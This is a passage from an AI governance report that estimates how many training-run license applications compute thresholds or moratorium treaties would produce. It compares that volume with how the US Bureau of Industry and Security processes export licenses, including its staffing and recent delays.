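The spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the documents they published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. To estimate the cost of their final runs, Denain and Wu divided the FLOP of each released model by the speed the chips likely sustained, then multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00. They matched each spending period with models released one quarter later, because developers pay for training before they release the model.

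OpenAI's figures are less direct because Epoch AI took them from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the latter spread over "multiple years" in the accounts. Epoch assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024. If the period were four years, total R&D compute would be $7 billion, and the share for final runs would fall to about 7 percent (calculation for this reference).

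MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6 to 24 percent. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its published figure covers fees to outside computing companies but not the cost of Z.ai's own hardware.

The method is also inconsistent about how fast chips run during reinforcement learning. The main text assumes 5 to 20 percent of their peak speed, but the appendix gives 1 to 10 percent. At the lower speeds, the same training costs more, which would raise the share for final runs.

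Denain and Wu expected followers to need fewer experiments than OpenAI, since followers can learn from the leaders' published work or train on output from the leaders' models. MiniMax's higher share fits this, but Z.ai's does not. The data cover only three developers and have wide margins of error, so it is too early to assume that smaller companies would submit fewer experiments for each finished model.

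All three shares measure spending in dollars, which is a weak guide to how many experiments are large. The remaining 77 to 90 percent pays for experiments of all sizes, unreleased models, basic research and generating training data. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Suppose final runs use chips at 35 percent of peak speed and everything else at 15 percent. If final runs receive 10 percent of the spending, they account for about 21 percent of the FLOP, and everything else uses roughly four times as much compute as they do.

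To turn this into a number of runs, suppose all the other compute goes to training experiments, and spread it evenly over the four tenfold ranges below the largest run. A developer with one final run a year would then carry out the following numbers of experiments (calculations for this reference; the even spread is a guess, since developers rarely publish the sizes of their experiments):

| Size of the final run | Experiments above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^25 | Above 10^24 |
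|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 1 | 13 | 130 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 4 | 43 | 430 |

These numbers are probably too high, because some of the compute is not used for training. But they show that experiments add few runs to the count when the threshold is near the size of the final run, and make up most of it when the threshold is a hundred times lower.

### How many developers can train above 10^26 FLOP

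In the Federal Register in September 2024, the Commerce Department estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" were above its reporting thresholds. The estimate covers computing clusters as well as models. The cluster threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at their peak speed of 10^15 each (calculation for this reference). A cloud company can own a cluster that large without training any large models. The department also thought that all or virtually all models then in use had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so very few of those companies can have completed a run that large. The estimate left out foreign companies, which a treaty body would have to count.

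Cost gives a better idea of who can train at this level. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, which cost $100 to $210 million at the rental prices that Denain and Wu use (calculation for this reference). MiniMax's entire R&D compute budget would have paid for about one such run and no experiments. If final runs take a tenth to a quarter of a developer's R&D compute budget, the developer needs to spend roughly $0.6 to $1.5 billion a year on R&D compute to afford one $150 million run.

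At least two developers are far above that level. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending for 2025 at about $9 billion. Anthropic's was reportedly $4.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's breakdown based on press reports. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, also have large enough fleets. Epoch AI estimates that the smallest of the five fleets at the end of 2025, SpaceXAI's, was equivalent to about 615,000 H100s. A run of 10^26 FLOP over 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s (calculation for this reference).

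There may be a few others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports uncertainty about how much compute Microsoft and Amazon devote to frontier models of their own. It also estimates that the five leading developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Enough chips therefore exist for many more developers to train above 10^26, if they can pay for them and have the staff to use them. Eight developers seems a reasonable working number for 2026, counting the five leaders and three more from among Microsoft, Amazon and the larger Chinese developers. A plausible range is 5 to 15. Both the working number and the range are judgments made for this report.

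The agency would have to count the companies that train models, not the owners of the hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, and Anthropic has agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A register of clusters would list that capacity under SpaceXAI, but Anthropic would apply for the licenses.

A run at 10^25 FLOP costs about $10 to $21 million, a tenth as much as one at 10^26. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent around $30 million on final runs, so each could afford one or two runs of that size (calculations for this reference). Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 therefore brings in more developers as well as more runs from each.

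### How often they start a large run

In the four quarters to March 2025, OpenAI had four new base models, but only one was above 10^26. GPT-4o took 1 to 5 × 10^25 in 2024. If OpenAI's final runs had kept growing fourfold a year, a model in the same position would take 1.6 to 8 × 10^26 in 2026, and OpenAI would then have two large base models a year above the threshold (calculation for this reference). One a year is also plausible, because GPT-5 shows that a company can skip this growth for a generation.

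It is hard to tell which 2026 releases are new base models and which are existing ones trained further. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Epoch AI was discussing GPT-5.5 by the following May. The numbering suggests that GPT-5.5 is a further-trained version of GPT-5's base, but OpenAI could have replaced the base without changing the first digit. By the same reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro looks like a new base model, and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, looks like a further-trained K2. Version numbers are weak evidence, so a licensing office would have to ask for each model's training history.

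The table combines these numbers into an estimate for 2026 at a threshold of 10^26. The central column uses the one-third rule for further training. The high column counts every later run on a covered model, assuming two per base model, which is the ratio in OpenAI's releases (calculations for this reference).

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| New base models per developer | 1 | 2 | 3 |
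| Further training that needs a license | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Experiments and unreleased models above 10^26 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Total per developer | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| Developers | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Runs that need a license in a year | 5 | 32 | 195 |

Half of the 32 runs in the central estimate produce new base models. These 16 models are slightly fewer than the about 20 that Epoch's median forecast implies for 2026. The high estimate is unlikely because it assumes 15 companies all train as often as the busiest one. The central estimate may also be too high, because it gives each of the three smaller developers as many runs as OpenAI. If each carried out only one, the total would be 23.

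The number of runs would be much higher at 10^24 FLOP, where the model bill of 2024 set its medium-concern tier. Eight developers with 130 experiments each would carry out about 1,000 runs above that threshold, not counting companies too small to train at 10^26 FLOP. Fifteen developers with 430 experiments each would carry out about 6,500 (calculations for this reference).

### The most that the hardware allows

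An upper limit follows from the number of chips:

runs per year = chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds per year ÷ FLOP per run

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it sustains in practice. One million H100-equivalents, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and running at 35 percent utilization, perform about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. That is enough for about 110 runs of 10^26 FLOP or 11,000 runs of 10^24 FLOP (calculation for this reference).

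Developers also need chips to serve their users, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's reported spending on training and on serving users suggests that about 60 percent went to R&D. The table assumes that every developer uses half its chips for R&D and that fleets stay at their end-of-2025 size (calculations for this reference from Epoch's estimates).

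| Developer | Fleet in H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Maximum runs of 10^26 a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 96 (69–121) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 87 (56–141) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 66 (47–95) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 55 (33–90) |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 34 (30–39) |

Together, the five could complete at most about 340 runs of 10^26 a year, or 34,000 of 10^24.

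Fleets grow quickly, so the limit for a particular year depends on when the chips arrive. OpenAI started 2025 with about 386,000 H100-equivalents. If its fleet grew at a steady rate, it averaged about 900,000 over the year, enough for 50 runs on the half used for R&D. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to grow about fourfold again in 2026, based on outside forecasts of its electricity use. That would raise the average to about 3.8 million and the limit to about 210 runs (calculations for this reference).

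How many runs a set of chips can complete also depends on the number format used in training. Chips perform more operations per second on numbers with fewer digits, and the European Commission's guidelines count every operation equally, whatever the format. Denain and Wu use a peak speed about 50 percent higher for models trained in an 8-bit format than for those trained in 16-bit. If all training switched to 8 bits at the same utilization, one million H100-equivalents could complete about 170 runs of 10^26 operations a year instead of 110 (calculation for this reference).

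The true number of runs is much lower, partly because 35 percent utilization is optimistic for much of the work. Reinforcement learning requires the model to generate many long answers, which uses chips inefficiently. At 10 percent utilization, a million H100-equivalents could complete only about 32 runs of 10^26 operations a year. Many experiments are also deliberately small, because developers use them to avoid expensive mistakes at full scale.

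Final runs are often several times larger than the threshold. If OpenAI spends a tenth of its 2026 R&D compute on final runs, it could do about 21 runs of exactly 10^26 FLOP, but only four the size of Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP (calculation for this reference). The central estimate of three final runs per developer is close to the second figure.

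## How would a moratorium change the number of applications?

Forecasts of how many models will be trained assume that developers can train whatever they can pay for. Under a moratorium they couldn't, so they would cancel some runs, shrink others and apply for exemptions. The number of applications would depend on where the limits are set and how many developers think applying is worthwhile.

### Limits in the draft agreements

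*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty written for the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors, who must be present at the data center. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same limits.

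The limit for further training of existing models is lower, at 10^23 FLOP. On Epoch AI's assumptions, each reasoning model that OpenAI built on GPT-4o took at least 10^23 FLOP of further training (calculation for this reference), so the draft would have stopped nearly all of them. People could still use existing models; *The Closing Window* (2026) states this explicitly for a regime based on the same design.

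Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. They set the ban threshold slightly below DeepSeek-V3's training compute, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, to leave a margin for better algorithms. The lower limit is high enough that hobbyists should not cross it by accident.

The ban thresholds in other drafts differ by up to a factor of a thousand. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would also ban systems above 10^24 FLOP, but would start regulating at 10^21. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists two proposed thresholds, 10^24 from Trager and others and 10^25 from the campaign group PauseAI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, two of which would ban runs only above 10^27 and regulate them from 10^25. Four of the eight would have an authority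 approve runs before training starts.

The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has a single limit, at 10^25 operations.

| Draft | Banned | Allowed with approval or under regulation | Left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | above 10^24 | 10^21–10^24 | below 10^21 |
| Scher and colleagues, new models | above 10^24 | 10^22–10^24 | below 10^22 |
| Scher and colleagues, further training of existing models | above 10^23 | 10^22–10^23 | below 10^22 |
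| Two proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten | above 10^27 | 10^25–10^27 | below 10^25 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, during the pause | 10^25 and above | none | below 10^25 |

### How many runs fall in each band

The next table estimates how many runs a year fall in each range while training is still unrestricted (calculations for this reference).

| Size of run in FLOP | Released models | Experiments at eight leading developers | Under MIRI's draft | Under the two 10^27 drafts |
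|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^27 | 6 | close to none | banned | banned |
| 10^26–10^27 | 17 | 8–32 | banned | regulated |
| 10^25–10^26 | 17 | 100–310 | banned | regulated |
| 10^24–10^25 | 6–22 | 900–3,100 | banned | free |
| 10^23–10^24 | 90–180 | 9,000–31,000 | needs approval | free |
| 10^22–10^23 | probably hundreds | no estimate | needs approval | free |

The table's top three counts of released models are for 2027 and come from Kumar and Manning's median forecast. The lower ones describe the pace up to mid-2025. Scher and colleagues put the number of models above 10^24 FLOP at 50 to 100 by mid-2025. Subtracting the 33 that Epoch AI lists above 10^25 leaves 17 to 67, which the table spreads over three years. For models between 10^23 and 10^24, the pace comes from Epoch AI's count of all models above 10^23. That count grew by 157 to 243 in the fourteen months to May 2025, depending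 on how many of the unconfirmed models from March 2024 were above 10^23. Between 70 and 85 percent of all the models it had counted were below 10^24. Part of the growth came from better searching, so the true pace may be slower.

The experiments column is much less certain because it relies on the earlier guess that developers spread their experimental compute evenly over runs of different sizes. That would mean about ten times as many runs for every tenfold reduction in size.

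Companies carry out nearly all the larger runs. Of the 81 models above 10^23 FLOP that Rahman and colleagues had confirmed by March 2024, companies developed 71, companies and universities jointly developed 6, universities developed 2 and government institutions developed 2. US organizations developed 43 of the 81 and Chinese organizations 19. A national licensing office would therefore receive applications for only some of the world's runs, while a treaty body would have to handle applications for all of them.

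Universities probably carry out a larger share of the smaller runs. Scher and colleagues estimate that a 10^22 FLOP run takes about a week on 16 H100s. Renting those chips for a week costs $4,000 to $8,000 at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour (calculation for this reference), which many university groups can afford. Rahman and colleagues' breakdown leaves these runs out because it starts at 10^23 FLOP.

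The two kinds of draft would have different applicants. With a ban at 10^27 and regulation from 10^25, most applications would come from the leading laboratories. With MIRI's limits, the laboratories' main runs would be illegal, and most applications would come from smaller companies and universities training non-frontier models.

### Runs that a ban makes pointless

MIRI's draft would eliminate most of the experiments in the table, including many below the limit. Many of them prepare for a much larger run and are of little use if nobody may carry it out. The draft also restricts runs above 10^22 to techniques on an approved list, which rules out experiments with new methods.

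The remaining applications would be for training that needs no more than 10^24 FLOP. Such training was common in 2024, when 86 percent of the 38 downloadable models in Rahman and colleagues' data used between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. Suppose developers still release 135 models a year in that range, typically using 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and each needs 13 experiments above 10^22 FLOP. With another 300 smaller models that each need one such experiment, the authority would receive about 2,500 applications a year (calculation for this reference; the 300 is a guess). That is far fewer than the number in the experiments column, but many times the number of frontier models.

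The number of applications could be higher if the leading laboratories switched to training smaller models. The five largest have enough chips for tens of thousands of runs of 10^24 FLOP a year. But they would probably use most of those chips to serve their existing models, which the draft allows.

Lowering the limits later would bring more runs under regulation. Miotti expects this to be necessary as algorithms improve, and the proposed treaty would have governments review the ban at least once a year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep pace, the authority would have to cut its limits by a factor of ten about every two years (calculation for this reference). MIRI's draft also restricts research into better algorithms, partly to slow this decline. If the restrictions worked, the limits could stay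 unchanged for longer.

### Whether developers would apply

A developer has reason to apply if the chance of approval multiplied by the run's value to the developer exceeds the cost of applying. Suppose an application takes $100,000 of staff time. For a run worth $50 million, any chance above 1 in 500 is enough. For a run worth $50,000, applying isn't worthwhile even if approval is certain (calculation for this reference, with invented inputs). A ban with rare exemptions may therefore discourage few applicants with high-value runs, while a slow or demanding procedure may discourage many with low-value runs.

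A leading laboratory may care more about secrecy than staff time. Under MIRI's draft, applicants must disclose all their training code and give officials supervised access to all their training data. The authority passes information about declared runs to both the US and Chinese governments. A company that regards its training methods as its main advantage might give up a run rather than disclose them.

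The draft lets the authority's director-general exempt activities judged safe, such as work on self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but any member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can veto an exemption. In another version of the text, *Article IV* on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, an exemption needs a two-thirds vote of the council. Both versions exempt kinds of activity, so one decision could cover many runs. Like a general authorization, it would save more applications than it creates. However, developers of general-purpose models would be unlikely to qualify.

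Some developers may hide a run if they expect a refusal. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centers above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, a data center of that size reaches 10^24 FLOP in about three days and 10^26 in about 290 (calculation for this reference). A run is therefore much easier to hide under a low compute limit, which makes the number of applications a less reliable measure of the number of runs. Enforcement costs also rise, because more people and organizations can break the rule.

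Severe penalties, by contrast, would add to reviewers' work. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act provides for up to 20 years in prison in some cases. Companies could also lose their federal charter, intellectual property and assets, according to *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan 2026), an opinion piece hostile to the bill. Developers near the limit would therefore want official confirmation that a run is exempt. Answering these requests would take reviewers' time even if nobody counted them as applications.

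### Redesigning runs to fit the limit

With a single limit, developers can avoid applying by training slightly smaller models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro might be an example, since its training compute appears to be just below the European threshold. But the compute estimate is too rough to tell, and the developer may have had other reasons for choosing that size.

A moratorium that bans training runs above one compute limit and requires approval above a lower one can increase the number of applications, because developers can redesign runs to stay under the ban. Under MIRI's draft, a developer that wanted to give an existing model 5 × 10^23 FLOP of further training could replace that forbidden run with six runs below 10^23 FLOP, each needing its own application (calculation for this reference). The authority could avoid this by adding the runs up or by licensing whole training plans.

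How strongly developers would react remains a guess, and Scher and colleagues' historical precedents are little help in predicting it. They point out that governments have declared 97 production facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that international inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities. An international body can evidently keep track of hundreds of sites, but these totals are no guide to how many applications a new license requirement would produce or deter, because a training run is much easier to shrink or split to avoid a rule than a reactor is.

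### The opening surge

When a license requirement takes effect, some runs are already in progress. Their number is the number of runs per year multiplied by the average run length in years. The central estimate for 2026 is 32 runs above 10^26 FLOP. If each lasts 100 days, about nine would be in progress on any given day (calculation for this reference). Under MIRI's draft, a government that discovers a run above the limits must halt it, and the run can resume only if the authority approves.

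Planned runs would add another 16 applications if developers apply in the first month for everything they intend to start in the next six. The office would then receive 25 applications that month, compared with fewer than three in a normal month. If runs were shorter, fewer would be in progress, but the applications for planned runs would still arrive together, so the first month would bring six to nine months' worth either way (calculations for this reference).

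A developer that knew the starting date could reduce the surge by finishing its training runs before then. Under MIRI's draft, that would only postpone the problem, because any later training of a finished model counts as further training and has the lower limit. If each of the 50 to 100 models above 10^24 had one update waiting, those updates alone would bring 50 to 100 applications, minus any for updates small enough to be exempt or large enough to be prohibited.

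At the same time, the authority would have to coordinate checks as governments locate every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and move it into a declared facility, which they must do within 120 days. Scher and colleagues suggest this could happen in stages, with clusters of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. A licensing office could phase in its requirement the same way, starting with the largest runs. Their plan for building up to the treaty also has the United States and China notify each other of major training runs beforehand, which would give the authority a count before it had to hire.

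Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the surge in applications would come at the end of the pause. If the pause lasted a year, developers would hold back about 40 new models above 10^25 FLOP, based on Kumar and Manning's numbers, minus any they cancelled or made smaller. They would also have had a year to prepare their applications.

### Five volumes to plan for

The table gives yearly volumes for 2027, excluding the opening surge and any changes developers make in response to the rule. The first three rows assume one license per released model. The range for models above 10^25 FLOP must extend well beyond 40, because Epoch forecasts 50 new models above 10^26 FLOP that year. A limit of 10^23 FLOP would produce about ten times as many applications as the last row, but only if larger runs remained legal (calculations for this reference).

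| What needs a license | Applications a year | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released models with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute | about 15 | Kumar and Manning's median is 14–16; Epoch AI's is about half that, but its aggressive scenario reaches 56 by 2030 | Medium |
| Released models above 10^26 FLOP | 20–50 | Median forecasts by Kumar and Manning and by Epoch AI | Low to medium; outsiders know of only three such models so far |
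| Released models above 10^25 FLOP | 40–70 | Kumar and Manning's median, and Epoch AI's median for 10^26 plus 17 smaller models | Medium |
| All runs above 10^25 FLOP, including experiments | 150–400 | The row above plus 100–340 experiments at eight developers | Low; developers rarely publish the sizes of their experiments |
| All runs above 10^24 FLOP, including experiments | 1,000–6,500 | 8 to 15 developers with 130–430 experiments each; the 2,500 applications estimated for MIRI's draft fall in the same range | Very low |

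## How does the US export licensing office handle tens of thousands of applications a year?

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 export license applications in 2025, nearly five times the highest estimate above for training runs. About 200 people worked on licensing at the bureau in 2024, and each application took roughly a day of one person's time on average. If reviewing a training run took no longer, one official could review all 32 runs in the central estimate for 2026 in a little over two months (calculation for this reference). But BIS can work this fast mainly because most export applications resemble earlier ones. Even so, its reviews have become much slower since 2023.

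### One application, step by step

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and of certain firearms and satellite parts. Suppose a US company wants to sell lasers to a research institute in India, and the rules require a license for that laser and destination. The company files an application describing the product, the buyer, everyone else involved in the sale, and the intended use. *Part 750* of the export regulations sets out what happens next.

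The clock starts when BIS registers the application in its electronic system. If officers later find a serious defect and cannot get it corrected, they return the application without action. A corrected version counts as a new application, so the clock restarts.

BIS has nine days for a first review. A licensing officer checks whether the company has classified the laser correctly and whether the sale needs a license. The officer also considers how reliable the institute and the other parties are, and looks at any intelligence about them. Within the nine days, BIS must ask for missing information, send the application back because the sale needs no license, approve it, announce that it intends to deny it, or refer it to other departments.

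The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review any application. Energy is mainly interested in nuclear proliferation, and Defense in products that affect national security and regional stability. State considers many of the same issues, along with missiles, sanctions, terrorism and crime control. A department can tell BIS that it does not need to see certain types of application, and BIS then decides those without that department's review.

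After BIS refers an application, each department has 10 days to point out missing information and 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. For missile, nuclear, chemical and biological cases, departments can consult standing groups of specialists from several agencies. A department that recommends denial must cite the law and the regulation behind its objection. If a department sends no properly reasoned recommendation within 30 days, BIS treats it as having no objection. An understaffed department therefore cannot block an application by ignoring it, but a risky application can also be approved without that department's expertise.

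If the departments disagree, the application moves up through a series of committees, each with its own deadline:

| Step | Days allowed | Running total (calculation for this reference) |
|---|---|---|
| First review by BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations from the other departments | 30 | 39 |
| Decision by the chair of the Operating Committee | 14 | 53 |
| Time to appeal | 5 | 58 |
| Vote of the Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 11 | 69 |
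| Time to appeal | 5 | 74 |
| Vote of the Export Administration Review Board | 11 | 85 |
| Time to appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

The regulations require BIS to resolve every application, or refer it to the President, within 90 days of registration. The time allowed for all the steps, including a dispute at every level, adds up to exactly 90 days. An undisputed application should take no more than about 39 days.

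Each successive appeal must also come from a more senior official. Only a Senate-confirmed presidential appointee, or someone acting in such a post, can take a case to the Advisory Committee. Only the head of a department can take it to the Review Board, where the Secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy vote. This discourages appeals over minor points, but a few difficult applications can take up cabinet members' time.

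Officials at the reviewing departments told the GAO that they had sometimes recommended denial only to start the dispute process, because BIS then shares more information. BIS keeps its reports on the reliability of foreign buyers on a classified website that few people at Defense and Energy can open, and Energy officials do not always know that a report exists. BIS processes applications in an unclassified system and refers them to the other departments through a classified one. If several agencies reviewed training licenses, they could have similar trouble getting information, especially if developers insisted on limiting who could see their code.

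If BIS intends to deny a license, it must notify the applicant within five days of the decision. The notice gives reasons, as far as national security allows, and lists any changes that would make BIS reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond. The denial becomes final on the 45th day unless BIS decides otherwise, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal.

### When the clock stops

The 90 days leave out several kinds of waiting. The clock stops while:

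- the applicant answers questions, or negotiates over conditions or a planned denial;
- a reviewing department waits for information it has requested;
- US officials check a foreign buyer before BIS decides, if they order and report the check promptly;
- a foreign government considers giving assurances about how the buyer will use the product;
- BIS consults other governments under an international arrangement;
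- Congress has notice of certain exports, which takes 30 days for militarily useful goods going to Iran, North Korea or Syria.

Satellite launches have a further exception, for security plans that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency must approve.

The official processing time can therefore be much shorter than the applicant's wait. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives a single average for all applications, without specifying whether it includes these pauses. Checks on foreign buyers probably add little to the average, because most reviews take place on paper. In fiscal 2025, BIS carried out 54 checks before issuing a license, or about one for every 560 applications it processed (calculation for this reference), compared with 1,786 after shipment.

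Reviewers would probably have to ask an applicant more questions about a training run than about an export, because they would have to understand a plan that nobody has carried out before. If the clock stopped for every question, a developer would have little idea from a 90-day limit when it could start training. The limit would still help somewhat, because none of BIS's exceptions allows the agency to stop the clock while its own leaders decide on policy.

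### Hours per application

Applications rose by 53 percent between 2013 and 2023, while the number of positions on the licensing side, a unit called Export Administration, hardly changed:

| Year | Applications processed | Funded positions, licensing side | Average processing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 24,782 | 217 | |
| 2023 | 37,943 | | 38 days |
| 2024 | about 40,700 (implied) | 218 | 60 days |
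| 2025 | about 30,500 | | 62 days |

The figures for 2013 and 2023 and the numbers of positions are for fiscal years, which begin in the previous October, and the other figures are for calendar years. BIS has not published a 2024 volume in its annual report for 2025. The 2024 volume in the table is derived from a fall of roughly 25 percent in 2025, which two people familiar with the data described in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, Transport Topics' reprint of an April 2026 Bloomberg investigation.

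BIS as a whole grew from 403 positions to 585, but only one of the new positions went to licensing. Enforcement gained 76, and 104 went to a new office that looks for foreign threats in US communications technology.

The 37,943 applications of 2023, divided among the 218 positions of 2024, come to about 174 per position. At 1,500 working hours a year, that leaves under nine staff-hours per application, compared with about 13 in 2013. Fourteen of the positions were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024, and counting only filled positions lowers the figure to about eight hours (calculations for this reference).

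This estimate overstates BIS's own work on applications, because the same unit also writes regulations and negotiates with other governments. In 2023, it processed 3,700 requests to classify products and 3,411 requests to determine whether a transaction needed a license, and 465 names went onto the Entity List of restricted foreign organizations. But the estimate leaves out the staff at Defense, Energy and State who reviewed the same applications, and the enforcement staff who checked buyers abroad.

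The two errors push the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody has published the figures needed to correct them. If the licensing side of BIS spent only half its time on applications, each one took about four hours. If it spent all its time on them, and the other departments together spent as long again, each took about 17 hours in total (calculations for this reference). Both figures are far below the 300 hours in the earlier example of a training license.

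The average also combines very different cases. BIS handles more than a hundred applications a day, many of them routine, according to people quoted in Transport Topics. If nine in ten took three hours each, the rest would have to take nearly 60 hours each to produce an average of 8.6 hours (calculation for this reference, with an invented split). These difficult cases would be a better guide to the work involved in a training license, but BIS does not report them separately.

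BIS also has not measured how many hours an application takes. The GAO found that BIS counts its applications, buyer checks and list changes but not the time or staff each takes. BIS did show the auditors a workload assessment from March 2024 that called for more technical and enforcement experts. It said it had based the numbers on a staffing model, but it did not include the model in the material it provided. In 2021, the consulting firm Deloitte estimated the workload of the new communications technology office, but that study did not cover licensing. Officials told the GAO that unstable funding discouraged them from forecasting beyond the next budget.

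The Commerce Department accepted the GAO's recommendation to draw up a long-term workforce plan. A new licensing office could have reviewers record their hours from the first application, which would give it usable workload data within a year.

### Why reviews became slower

The average processing time rose from 38 days in fiscal 2023 to 60 in 2024 and 62 in 2025. Critics of the current administration tend to leave out the 2024 figure. In a July 2026 letter, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, compared 2025 with 2023 and asked whether reduced staffing was the reason for the increase (Senate Banking Committee 2026). But the large staff losses came after President Trump took office in January 2025, so they can't explain the increase in fiscal 2024.

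One weakness of the 60-day figure for 2024 is that it comes from the fiscal 2025 annual report, in which the next administration compares its own record favorably with its predecessor's. Warren was still asking for the 2024 annual report in July 2026. Without it, outsiders cannot easily check the figure or see which kinds of application became slower.

Harder cases and more disputes might explain part of the increase in 2024. BIS told the GAO that its workload had grown because of controls on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine and closer scrutiny of exports to China. However, much of that growth began before or during fiscal 2023, when the average was still 38 days.

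A change in how BIS handled license conditions fits the timing better. Other departments had complained that BIS removed conditions they had recommended, such as limits on sending a technology on to China. In 2023, BIS agreed to send such disagreements to the dispute process instead, which it acknowledges lengthens processing. Neither BIS nor the GAO says how many applications this affected.

New rules on firearms may have contributed too. A 2024 rule, which BIS has since largely withdrawn, required licenses for sending sporting shotguns and gun optics to US allies. It also shortened the validity of firearms licenses and required more documents (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026). Shorter validity means exporters have to apply more often. If BIS did process about 40,700 applications in 2024, it handled 7 percent more than in 2023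 with about the same staff (calculation for this reference). That increase alone seems too small to explain a 58 percent longer wait, unless the office was already working at its limit.

#### Departures

By April 2026, nearly a fifth of the 218 people on the licensing side had left, according to Bloomberg's review of professional profiles and the agency's website. At least 15 of those who left were licensing officers. Ten of the 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025, some more than once. Nine of the departed officials had been at BIS for a decade or more.

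The number of applications fell at the same time, so the remaining staff may not have had more work. With a fifth of the positions empty, each person would have had about 175 applications in 2025, almost the same as in 2023 (calculation for this reference, assuming no replacements). The actual number was probably a little lower, because the departures were spread over more than a year. Losing experienced people could still slow the difficult cases, which depend on judgment and technical knowledge. It could also weaken reviews without slowing them, which would not show up in processing times.

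#### Policy holds

Soon after the new administration took office, BIS told its licensing officers to suspend all processing. The pause lasted for months, according to Transport Topics, which cites a person familiar with the matter and photos of an officer's operating procedures. In August 2025, officials told Reuters that the backlog was the worst in more than 30 years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export*.

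Staff also blame Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. One current and two former employees told NPR that he personally screens every application for fear of a wrong decision, according to WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026). His predecessors rarely commented on individual applications, and the regulations give his post a defined role only in appeals. At 2025 volumes, he would receive about 122 applications every working day and could spend about four minutes on each if he did nothing else for eight hours (calculation for this reference). He reportedly has software that speeds up these checks and lets him block any license, so he may only glance at most applications.

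Uncertainty about policy can delay an application even after its review is complete. Kate Koren, a former BIS official who left in January 2026, told NPR that the bureau's leaders could not tell whether the administration wanted to protect American technology from China or sell more of it there. Hiring more reviewers may not speed up an office with this problem. Training licenses could face the same delays if a government had not decided how much risk to accept.

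A person familiar with the bureau's operations acknowledged that the administration had taken more control of the bureau's work but denied that this had caused a backlog. The person described many of those who left as disgruntled employees who did not want to change how they worked.

#### The government shutdown

In late 2025, a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews at BIS and the other departments. If all work had stopped, each application pending at the start would have taken 43 days longer, and those filed during the shutdown about 21 days longer on average. For reviews that normally take 60 days, that would have added a little under 10 days to the average across a full year's applications. The effect on the 2025 figure would have been smaller, because BIS decided some of the delayed cases in 2026 (calculations for this reference).

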